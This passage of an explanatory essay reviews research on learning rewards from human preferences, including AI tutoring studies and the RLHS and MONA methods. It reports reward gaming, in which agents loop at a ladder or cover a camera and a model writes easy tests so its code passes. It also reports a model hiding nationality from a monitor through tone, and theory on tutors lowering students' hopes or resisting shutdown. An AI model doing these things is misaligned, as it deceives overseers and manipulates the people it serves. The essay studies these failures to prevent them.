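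Marklund and colleagues have proved their result on small mistakes only for this example, and leave a general theorem for later. They define the confusion of reward and value as an exact weighted mixture of the two, and say that real fitted rewards probably won't have such a neat form. They still expect people's anticipation of later rewards to influence fitted rewards heavily. That seems likely, given how people judged the van, but nobody has measured how often this influence leads a program to get stuck.

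### The top of the ladder

Programs got stuck like this long before anyone proved a theorem about it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to steer a bicycle, using a hand-written reward function that rewarded it for moving closer to a goal. The program learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting reward each time it approached, and never arrived.

The best-known case with a learned reward comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play old video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video of one trained program in which the learned reward rises as the player climbs the ladder. The program then stays on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the program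 could collect the reward for completion only once, but it could keep collecting the reward for being on the ladder as long as it stayed there.

Another of these programs got stuck in a similar-looking way, but probably for a different reason. In Private Eye, the player walked back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped up and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the fitted reward counted almost catching the suspect as a success.

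Continued feedback can fix such mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found programs persistently exploiting errors in the reward only when people had stopped giving feedback and the reward stayed fixed. Someone who sees the player sitting on a ladder will start to prefer other segments, and the fitted reward for sitting there will fall. But this depends on someone noticing the mistake. That takes a few seconds in a video game, whereas an assistant that keeps a student revising could look conscientious for months.

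### An assistant that maximises hours at the desk

Suppose a developer uses the standard method to fit a reward function to the student's choices between pairs of evenings. The student prefers evenings of study because they help her pass, so the fitted function gives time at the desk a high reward. The assistant then tries to maximise her hours at the desk by adding to her reading list, suggesting that she go over chapter four again, and never telling her that she knows a topic well enough. Both conditions hold for her. She can pass only once in three years, but she can sit at the desk every evening, and doing so has a true reward of −1.

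A fixed exam date limits the damage. In the three-state example, the program can reach the end state only by leaving the means state, but the student's exam will come whatever the assistant does. At worst, she studies far more than she needed to and enjoys her evenings less. The danger is greater when people decide when they are ready. A violinist could audition next month or practise for another year, and an assistant that was rewarded for her practice would recommend another year every time she asked.

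Marklund and colleagues describe a similar risk with an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A therapist might ask a patient to resist washing her hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If a developer fits a reward to experts' choices between therapy transcripts, the short periods of resistance will probably earn some reward. A cured patient stops coming, so the program could earn more by repeatedly asking her to resist for just one minute. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but the program might then repeat some other step of the treatment.

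They apply the same reasoning to switching a program off. If people want the program to shut down, but the fitted reward function also rewards steps towards shutting down, the program may earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

### Three models of choice

A better model of how people choose might separate means from ends. Researchers have mainly compared three. The standard model scores a segment by its sum of rewards. In their study of the delivery van, Knox and colleagues proposed scoring it by *regret*, which is how much worse the person's actions were than the best ones available:

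regret = sum over all steps of (value of the best action − value of the action taken)

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed the *bootstrapped return*, which adds what the person expects to follow:

bootstrapped return = sum of rewards + value the person expects from the last state onward

Suppose one student is doing badly on a course and another is doing well. For both, an evening of study has a reward of −1 and an evening out has a reward of 1. The struggling student can expect a future worth 60 after studying and 50 after going out. The strong student can expect one worth 90 after studying and 80 after going out.

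| Evening | Sum of rewards | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling student studies | −1 | 0 | 59 |
| Struggling student goes out | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| Strong student studies | −1 | 0 | 89 |
| Strong student goes out | 1 | 8 | 81 |

Someone who judges by the sum of rewards prefers the evenings out, while someone who judges by regret or by the bootstrapped return prefers each student to study. Regret and the bootstrapped return give different rankings when the segments start from different places. Regret ranks the struggling student's evening of study above the strong student's evening out, because the struggling student made the better decision. The bootstrapped return reverses that order, because the strong student still ends up in a better position.

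The models can also differ when luck affects the outcome. Under the regret model, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and how the question is asked.

Marklund and Van Roy worked out when each method, given unlimited answers, would find a reward function that matches what the person wants. The table's rows show how the person really chooses, and its columns show how the method assumes they choose.

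| How the person chooses | Assumes sum of rewards | Assumes regret | Assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does best because the method fits two functions at once, one for the person's rewards and one for her expectations, which may be wrong. If the student sticks to one topic because she wrongly believes she learns more that way, the method can attribute the preference to her belief rather than to her tastes. In chess, it can likewise learn that someone likes capturing the queen only because she expects it to help her win.

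Fitting two functions takes many choices. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same goal from both, but needed about 15,000 choices from each to bring its typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. At ten seconds per choice, a real person would need about 42 hours. Learning was also slower when the expected future counted for more relative to immediate rewards. This is a problem for the student, because the pass may be worth a thousand times as much to her as one evening.

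The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return because the researchers had programmed them to, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran newer experiments with people but left bootstrapped return for later work. They tried to get people to follow a chosen preference model rather than find the one people already follow. People came close to judging by the sum of rewards or by regret when they saw the relevant numbers or had practised. Practice in one task didn't carry over to a new one, possibly because it was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but less reliably.

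If people could learn to judge only what happens within a segment, the standard method's assumption about them would be correct. A tutor could try this by asking the student to ignore the exam and say which evening she enjoyed more. The student might find the exam hard to ignore, because knowing that an evening was useful can make it more enjoyable.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other models, including some that give extra weight to the critical moments in a segment. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model that falls between the sum-of-rewards model and the regret model, on the grounds that people may prefer a segment that ends closer to the goal even when both segments have the same total reward.

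### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, the standard method learns the *advantage* of each action. This is less dangerous than learning the value function. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state, so the best action always has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one.

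A program that treats the exact advantage as its reward still behaves correctly, because advantage measures how good a move is compared with the alternatives. In the three-state example, moving on from the means has an advantage of 0, while staying there has an advantage of about −1.19, so the program moves on. If the program treated value as its reward, it could collect that reward repeatedly by staying at the means, because value measures how good it is to be in a state.

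In practice, the fitted advantages contain errors, which can give a positive total to a loop, a series of steps that ends where it began. A program that doesn't discount will then go round the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the program will try to finish even when it would do better to carry on. In 1,080 training runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared programs that added up the fitted advantages with programs that took the action with the highest one. The two kinds performed differently in only 75 runs, and the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. So the mistake is usually harmless, but it can determine whether a program ever finishes.

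A related problem arises even when people do judge by the sum of rewards. If the segments they compare are the same length, adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes both sums equally, so developers can't infer that amount from people's choices. But the amount can reverse what the program tries to do. A program that gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal will hurry there, but if 2 is added to each reward, so that it gets +1 instead, it will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Developers can reduce the problem by extending the segments past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step.

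People's choices may also give no evidence of how much they discount the future. When each segment is only one step long, its sum is a single immediate reward, which has full weight whatever the discount factor. Under the standard model, a patient person and an impatient one with the same rewards would therefore give the same answers. The developer then has to pick a discount factor without evidence, even though it can change which behaviour is best. In their earlier paper, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to identify the best behaviour even if nobody knows the discount factor. The proof assumes that the person has a single discount factor, so it doesn't cover someone whose preferences change as time passes.

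In training language models to hold conversations, developers have in effect set the discount factor to 0, according to Knox and colleagues. The model is trained to get the highest score for its next reply, regardless of the rest of the conversation. This is reasonable if people look ahead when they compare replies, because the score then already includes the future. It would be hard to justify if people judged replies only by their immediate reward. Adding up forward-looking scores over a long task is dangerous, however, because the value of the final outcome may be counted again at every step.

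### When the effort is part of the goal

A developer who worries about rewarding the means may decide to reward only results. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto similarly advise keeping ideas about how to reach a goal out of the reward. This works well for chess, where everyone agrees that winning is the goal. It can go wrong with a student who values studying for its own sake, because an AI assistant rewarded only for her results will treat the studying as unnecessary effort and remove it.

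Things that began as means can become ends. Marklund and colleagues mention the idea that people have a built-in desire to play because play indirectly helped their ancestors survive and have children. An assistant that concluded children play only to improve their fitness, and offered them a more efficient exercise programme, would have misunderstood them. Experiments on learned industriousness suggest that effort can also become rewarding, at least slightly.

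Even with the bootstrapped return, the learned reward may mistake the student's effort for her goal. Suppose her choices show that an evening of study is better than an evening out by 2. She may enjoy studying, with a reward of 2, and expect nothing more from it, or she may dislike it, with a reward of −1, and expect it to improve her future by 3. These explanations differ only by a version of potential-based shaping, which cancels out when she compares segments that start from the same point. If she only makes such comparisons, both explanations fit her choices equally well, however many she makes. To separate them, she would have to compare segments with different starting points, such as an evening in her first month and an evening in her last.

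A program that only predicts whether she will study doesn't need to tell them apart, but what an assistant should do to change how she studies depends on which is true. Suppose the assistant can write a summary that takes no time to read and teaches her everything she would have learned in an evening. If she dislikes studying, the summary is worth 3 to her and the evening of study is worth 2, so she gains 1. If she enjoys studying, the summary is worth nothing to her, and she loses the 2 she would have had from the evening. On these figures, the assistant should replace the evening only if it assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to her disliking the work. It would do better to offer her the summary and let her decide.

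Marklund and Van Roy found that their method learned faster when both segments in a comparison ended in the same state, because the expected future was then identical and cancelled out. A tutor could use the same kind of comparison by asking the student to choose between an evening of hard problems and an easy evening that would leave her knowing exactly as much. If she prefers the hard problems, she probably values something about the work itself.

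The comparison is less clear if she wants to earn the pass. Two evenings that teach her the same amount may not leave her in the same position, because after the easy one she will feel that the pass is less her own. If the program's description of her state includes only what she knows, it will misread her preference for the harder evening as enjoyment of hard problems. It might then give her puzzles for fun and do her exam preparation for her, which she wanted to do herself. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their method makes a strong assumption by defining a person's rewards in terms of states that the program can observe.

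People may take longer to notice that an assistant has removed effort they valued than that it has added effort they didn't. A violinist whose assistant keeps telling her to practise for another year will eventually ask why she never auditions. A student whose assistant has taken over the work she enjoyed will pass sooner, with better marks and fewer hours of work. A developer who checks only those figures will conclude that the assistant is working well.

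## What training on immediate approval leaves out

Developers of chat assistants often see neither marks nor hours of work, and rely heavily on ratings that people give during a conversation or just after it. A student who rates her tutor's explanation tonight can report whether it was clear and whether she enjoyed the evening, but not how it affected her exam result, because she hasn't taken the exam yet. At most, her rating also reflects what she expects to happen later, just as the bootstrapped return includes an estimate of future reward.

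Suppose an AI tutor can either write out the solution to a student's problem or give her hints. Reading the solution is pleasant, worth 2 to her, and working from hints is frustrating, worth −1. She expects to learn equally from both and values that learning at 5, so she rates the solution 7 and the hints 4. In fact the later benefit is 1 from the solution and 6 from the hints, so their true values are 3 and 5. A tutor trained on her ratings would learn to write out solutions, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

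Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They argue that the benefits of AI tend to come quickly, so ratings capture them, while many of the harms build up through repeated use. For example, a chatbot companion can relieve loneliness tonight, but someone who gets used to a companion that never disagrees may come to find other people difficult. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which AI made them more productive at first while their expertise gradually declined.

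Much of Denton and colleagues' review concerns what could happen, and some of its evidence is favourable, such as the finding that AI companions seem to reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. They also don't blame training alone for the harms they describe. But their main argument doesn't depend on the delayed effects being bad, because immediate ratings would miss a delayed benefit just as easily.

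Some developers also train models to follow written principles, which reduces the reliance on ratings. Denton and colleagues point out that this still usually means judging one reply at a time. A principle such as "help people learn" might favour hints, but only if whoever applies it already knows that hints work better.

### Clicks, views and coming back

Developers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see, met this problem earlier. At first they trained their systems to get as many clicks, views and likes as possible. Researchers and platforms then found that these measures often diverged from what served people in the longer term, so many platforms turned to longer-term measures, mostly of whether people kept using the platform. According to Denton and colleagues, pursuing that goal can fail to prevent harms such as addiction, and can even make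 them worse.

A tutoring company could easily repeat this mistake by treating long subscriptions as evidence of learning. A student might subscribe for three years because she is learning a great deal or because she can't do her homework without the tutor, and she might cancel after six months because she is disappointed or because she has learned to study alone. A longer-term measure doesn't help if it rewards dependence. Some platforms have tried asking users directly about their well-being, but Denton and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

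### Fifteen minutes of easy answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested whether people who get help with a task become less able, or less willing, to do it alone. The experiments had a total of 1,222 participants in the United States, recruited online.

In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first twelve problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. The other group did all fifteen alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treated skipping as a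 sign of giving up.

The table gives the average share of the last three problems that people solved or skipped in each experiment.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a test that people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only 6 of the 191 in the assisted group. The unaided group therefore probably lost most of its weakest members, while the assisted group kept them.

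The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone began with three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the unaided group a panel of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the assistant, so that both groups lost something. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.239).

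The losses were mostly among the 61 per cent of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the last problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the unaided group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, but that is a poor test of how much someone cares. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the unaided group. Neither group had help from the AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use it.

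In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from SAT practice material. One group had the assistant for five questions, and then everyone answered three alone. This time the differences in both solving and skipping were significant. This is the best evidence that people gave up more readily, although only 168 people remained after exclusions.

Together, the experiments show fairly convincingly that getting easy answers for a short time can make people do worse immediately afterwards. They can't show a lasting loss of persistence, because the sessions took about 15 minutes and the researchers tested people immediately after removing the assistant. Someone who loses a calculator halfway through a test may be annoyed for five minutes but fine the next day. The unaided groups had also practised more on their own, which could explain some of the gap in correct answers without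 any change in persistence.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect might grow with longer use. People who get instant answers may come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it used to. And people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments tested neither idea, but both could matter a lot to a student with three years of study ahead.

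### Longer studies

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions over a term. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor based on the same model, and some with only their books and notes. Teachers had supplied the tutor with solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

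The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent compared with books and notes, and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used books and notes, a loss of about 5 marks out of 100, while the tutor group scored about the same as the books group. The tutor's hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice marks didn't carry over to the exam.

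*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. Students who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, though they hadn't. A developer who asked the students for ratings that afternoon would have missed a loss that the exam had already measured.

These exams came straight after practice, so they don't measure lasting effects either. *AI Didn't Break Learning; It Removed the Need to Try* (2026) describes a trial in which 120 undergraduates in Brazil took an unannounced test after 45 days. Those who had used ChatGPT to study scored about 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without AI. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) use a ten-year panel of mathematics learners and report that generative AI reduced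 both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. A panel can follow learning for much longer than an experiment, but other changes over the same years are harder to rule out as causes.

AI can also improve learning over a whole course. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Teachers designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. Most teachers made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Scores on exams taken without AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

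The tools didn't detectably change students' satisfaction with their courses, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. A developer who looked only at course ratings would have had no reason to prefer these tools to nothing.

### Waiting for the result

One way to put late outcomes into training is to wait for them. A developer could randomly assign students to different versions of a tutor, wait for the exam, and reward the version whose students did best. Li and colleagues successfully did the measuring part of this. This approach also doesn't rely on anyone's predictions.

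Waiting for results produces little information. After three semesters, the researchers could estimate only an average effect, with a wide margin of error. The teachers had used AI in 33 different ways, and the trial was too small to show which uses helped. Training a language model, by contrast, usually takes many thousands of comparisons between individual replies.

Denton and colleagues add that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and that people's lives change for many reasons besides AI. The evidence also tends to arrive after developers have finished the model. By the time the student sits her exam, the company will probably have replaced the tutor from her first year several times.

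### Predicting the result from early signs

A developer who doesn't want to wait for exam results could train on something measurable next week that has predicted them in the past. Susan Athey and colleagues (2019) showed how well such early measures can work for estimating a programme's effects. They combined early employment figures from a job-training programme in California into a prediction of later employment. After only a year and a half, researchers could have used this prediction to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

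The method assumes that the early signs capture every way the programme affects the later result. This assumption fails for practice marks. In the Turkish school, the plain chatbot raised practice marks but lowered exam marks, even though students who do well in practice normally do well in the exam too. A tutor trained to raise practice marks could therefore have learned to make students worse at mathematics.

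A short test a week later, taken without help, would be a better sign of how the student will do in the exam. Training on the test score could still make it misleading, because a tutor could raise the score by drilling the student on that week's likely questions. The developer would need one long study to find a good early sign, and another after each round of training to check that it still predicted the exam result. This would take less time than waiting three years for every result, but the developer would still have to wait for the long studies.

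### Asking again with hindsight

People could also give their ratings after seeing how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution but can't see the products' features and has to ask the chatbot. If the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, a false "yes, it has 8K" earns a good rating, because the customer expects to be pleased with the television.

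In this method, the customer first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television doesn't have 8K, and the customer gives a rating only after that. The chatbot can't improve the simulated television by exaggerating, so it gains much less from raising false hopes. During training, a language model also played the customer.

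The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people. They scored each outcome as −1 if the product was unsuitable, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. They measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
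| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Training with simulated hindsight helped even when the simulation wasn't very good. In tests with simulated customers, a small chatbot trained on immediate ratings got an average purchase score of −0.71. The score was 0.18 when a much larger model simulated the hindsight, and 0.12 when the chatbot's own model did.

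Whether a television has 8K resolution is a yes-or-no question, and the human study took about five minutes. But to rate a hint with hindsight, a student would need a simulation of how it affected an exam three years later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when an outcome depends on many stages.

They also prove a limit on how much hindsight can miss if it stops after N steps. When someone compares two assistants, the error is at most

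γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Without the first factor, this is the largest difference in return that any two assistants could have, so the hindsight could miss up to γ^(N+1) of that difference. With γ at 0.99 per evening, a month of hindsight could miss up to 73 per cent, and a year up to about 3 per cent. With γ at 0.999, even a year could miss up to 69 per cent. A higher γ means the student cares more about the distant future, so the simulation has to run for longer.

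A developer could ask real people for their views months later, but training would then have to wait for the answers. Hindsight can also be biased. Experiments on effort justification suggest that people come to value what they have suffered for, so a graduate might approve of three miserable years that did her no good.

### Judging each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach. They keep outcomes out of the ratings and rely on someone's foresight. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the whole task, and the program learns to take the action with the highest

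immediate reward + overseer's approval

Training on immediate approval gives no weight to rewards from later steps, as if the discount factor γ were 0. The program can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

This would prevent the mistake in the three-state example, where a program that added up the fitted rewards stayed at the means. A program that looks only one step ahead moves on to the end, which has a slightly higher fitted reward.

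The researchers tested their method, MONA, on tasks in which a program could cheat over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

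In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't detect the hints. With MONA, the model received the same feedback at each step but didn't learn to hint at nationality.

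The main drawback is that the program can't easily learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Similarly, a teacher who wrongly believed that students should study one topic at a time would train a tutor to teach that way.

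*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms where human tutors reviewed messages drafted by an AI model and approved the vast majority without edits. This suggests that people can review single messages in a real classroom, but the researchers say that measuring longer-term effects on learning would need a different approach, so the trial can't show how well the tutors' approval predicted lasting learning.

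MONA also doesn't stop a program from flattering the overseer in a single reply, which is the kind of problem that hindsight addresses. Basing approval on simulated outcomes would combine the two, but when Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task, the cheating came back. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and based approval on the result. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

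MONA's developers therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight, and expect it to be safer to rely on foresight and deal with flattery by other means, at least for future systems far more capable than people. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, because people could still detect most cheating and correct the reward.

Whether people should rate an AI's advice immediately or after seeing the outcome depends on which they are more likely to misjudge, the advice or the outcome. A shopper can easily check a television after buying it but can't easily tell beforehand whether a chatbot is lying about it, so waiting to rate the advice helps. Waiting helps less when a program can make the outcome itself look good.

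### Changing the student or the test

Farquhar and colleagues tested a program in a simple simulated world where it earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the block going in. A program that planned far enough ahead used one of two blocks to cover the camera, then pushed both into the hole and collected the reward twice. When the researchers let the program plan further ahead, it generally got better at the task but also became more likely to block the camera.

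The MONA paper also proves, more generally, that a program trained on the sum of its future rewards has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while one trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the present ones. For a tutor, the later states include what the student wants, and the later rewards may include the student's survey answers.

Suppose a company rewards its tutor according to how close a student's exam mark is to the mark she hopes for when she takes the exam. At the start of the year she hopes for 80, and without help she would get 60. A year of good teaching would raise her mark to 70, which leaves a gap of 10. If the tutor instead spends the year persuading her that 60 is good enough, there is no gap. The tutor gets more reward for lowering her hopes, and she may sincerely say that she is satisfied. If the tutor also sets the exam, it can increase its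 reward by making the exam easier.

This can happen without the tutor intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high reward, and that can include changing the person who gives the reward.

An assistant can change people even if nobody rewards it for doing so. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences by making choices and using things, so an assistant they use often will affect what they want. For example, after choosing between two options they liked almost equally, people often like the chosen one more. Training on immediate approval can therefore change people by accident, as may have happened to people who got used to instant answers. Training on distant outcomes adds a reward for changing people in whatever way raises the final score.

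So far, the evidence that a program would learn to make people easier to satisfy by lowering their hopes over months comes from theory and small artificial tasks. People have some protection because credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a result, is difficult. To learn by trial and error that lowering a student's hopes makes her more satisfied at the end of the year, an AI tutor would have to connect that satisfaction with remarks it made months before. Better methods of credit assignment would weaken this protection. A language model may also need less trial and error, because its training text includes a great deal about how people persuade one another.

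Good teachers change what their students want. A student who took up probability only to pass an exam may end up loving it. Forbidding all influence therefore can't solve the problem. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers instead govern how an assistant changes people's preferences, so that the changes happen without manipulation and people would endorse them on reflection. The developer of an AI tutor would then have to distinguish a student who has come to love the subject from one who has learned to expect less of herself, even if both give the tutor five stars.

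## What a value-learning system would have to represent

An AI tutor that knows only how satisfied a student is cannot tell whether she has come to love her subject or has lowered her hopes. A *value-learning system*, an AI that infers what people care about and bases its objective on that, would have to track separately several things that a single score combines. The table lists seven of them.

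| Part | Data it needs | What it works out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, apart from beliefs | Choices with different consequences, and what she says she expects | What she wants for its own sake, and what she thinks leads to what | Mistaking a means for an end, or an error for a taste |
| Discount function | The same offers at different delays | How much weight she gives to later results, perhaps separately for each goal | Inferring impatience from a wrong guess about rewards |
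| Effort and earning | Private choices between easy and hard ways to the same result | Whether she likes the work, and whether the result must be her own | Removing work she valued, or keeping work she hated |
| Temporal standpoints | Plans, commitments, choices in the moment and regrets | A separate ranking of the options for each standpoint | Averaging them, or using only the latest |
| Change | The same questions over months, and similar students without the tutor | How her wants are changing, and how much of this the tutor caused | Holding her to an old wish, or counting its own influence as her growth |
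| Memory | A record of past choices, work and help | What today's choice means, given the earlier ones | Treating every evening as the first |
| Uncertainty | Everything above | A probability for each explanation, and whether a question is worth asking | Asking constantly, or becoming sure too soon |

### Keeping wants apart from expectations

The student's wish to study combines what she gets from studying itself with what she expects it to lead to. Standard reward learning can merge the two, as Marklund and colleagues showed. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, separates them. The value of an outcome o to a person is

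V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself. The impact on x is the difference that o makes, in the person's own view, to the chance of x, multiplied by how much x matters to her.

In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Avoiding flu is worth 100 to her, and she thinks the vaccination lowers her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The vaccination is therefore worth 15 to her, all of it impact. If she learns she is already immune, it is worth nothing. A system that had only learned that Miriam likes vaccinations would keep booking them, and it would have no reason to predict that she would avoid a colleague with flu.

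A tutor that represents what a student expects separately from what she wants could correct her expectations without changing what she wants. Kanwal and Tran similarly use separate variables for the state of the world, a person's beliefs about it and her preferences, because an assistant can change all three.

The system must also estimate the discount function separately, because a patient student who hates studying can make the same choices as an impatient one who mildly dislikes it. For effort, it needs one number for how pleasant or unpleasant the work is and another for how much less a pass is worth to the student if someone else does the work. Inzlicht and colleagues' formula leaves out the second number. A simple way to include it would be to multiply the value of the pass by the share of the work the student did herself.

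### An answer, a hint or silence

Suppose the student gets stuck on a probability problem one evening and asks her tutor for the answer. The tutor can give it, offer a hint, or stay silent and let her keep trying. Real tutors have finer choices, and *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) lists eight levels of help, from encouragement, through a leading question about the next step, to the full solution.

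As in the earlier example, reading the answer is worth 2 to her tonight and adds 1 to her later prospects. Working from a hint is worth −1 tonight and adds 6 later. Staying stuck is worth −3 tonight, and adds 8 later if she then solves the problem alone and nothing if she doesn't. After two minutes stuck, she has a 75 per cent chance of solving it, so silence adds 6 later on average. After twenty minutes, her chance is 25 per cent, so silence adds 2.

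These figures assume the cost reading, in which she studies only to pass. In the intrinsic reading, she enjoys the struggle, so tonight's rewards are 0 for the answer, 1 for the hint and 3 for silence. The earned reading differs from the cost reading only in that the answer adds nothing to her later reward, because the work wasn't hers.

| Total value | Cost reading | Intrinsic reading | Earned reading |
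|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hint | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Silence, after two minutes | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Silence, after twenty minutes | −1 | 5 | −1 |

If a student enjoys the struggle, silence is better when she has been stuck for two minutes, but after twenty a hint is best whatever she is working for. The tutor therefore has to know how long she has been stuck as well as what she wants. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) recommends making the type and amount of help depend on this, and points out that tests of single replies can't show whether a tutor adapts when its first hint fails.

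The answer scores badly here only because she learns so little from reading it. If the company improved its explanations until reading one added 6 to her prospects, the answer would be worth 8 on the cost reading, more than the hint, but would still be worth 2 on the earned reading. A tutor that did not assign a number to earning would then give the answer to a student who wanted to do the work herself.

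### Why she asked for the answer

On all three readings she would do better with a hint, yet she asked for the answer. She may wrongly believe, as before, that reading a solution teaches her as much as a hint. Or she may know the true figures but give later benefits only half their weight tonight, which makes the answer worth 2.5 to her and the hint worth 2.

The tutor could find out whether the student has the wrong belief or is only tempted tonight by asking her to choose the kind of help she will get next week. If she has the wrong belief, she will choose answers again, and the tutor can tell her about the experiments in which students who practised with easy answers did worse alone. If she is only tempted tonight, she will choose hints for next week, because she already knows that practising with easy answers would leave her worse at working alone. The tutor then has to decide between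 what she wants now and what she wants for next week.

Temptation explains her request only if it is fairly strong, because she prefers the answer only when she gives later benefits less than 0.6 of their full weight. At 0.75, the average Cheung and colleagues found for non-monetary rewards, she would choose the hint. On these figures, a wrong belief is the likelier explanation, and a tutor that attributed every request for an answer to weak will would often be unfair to her.

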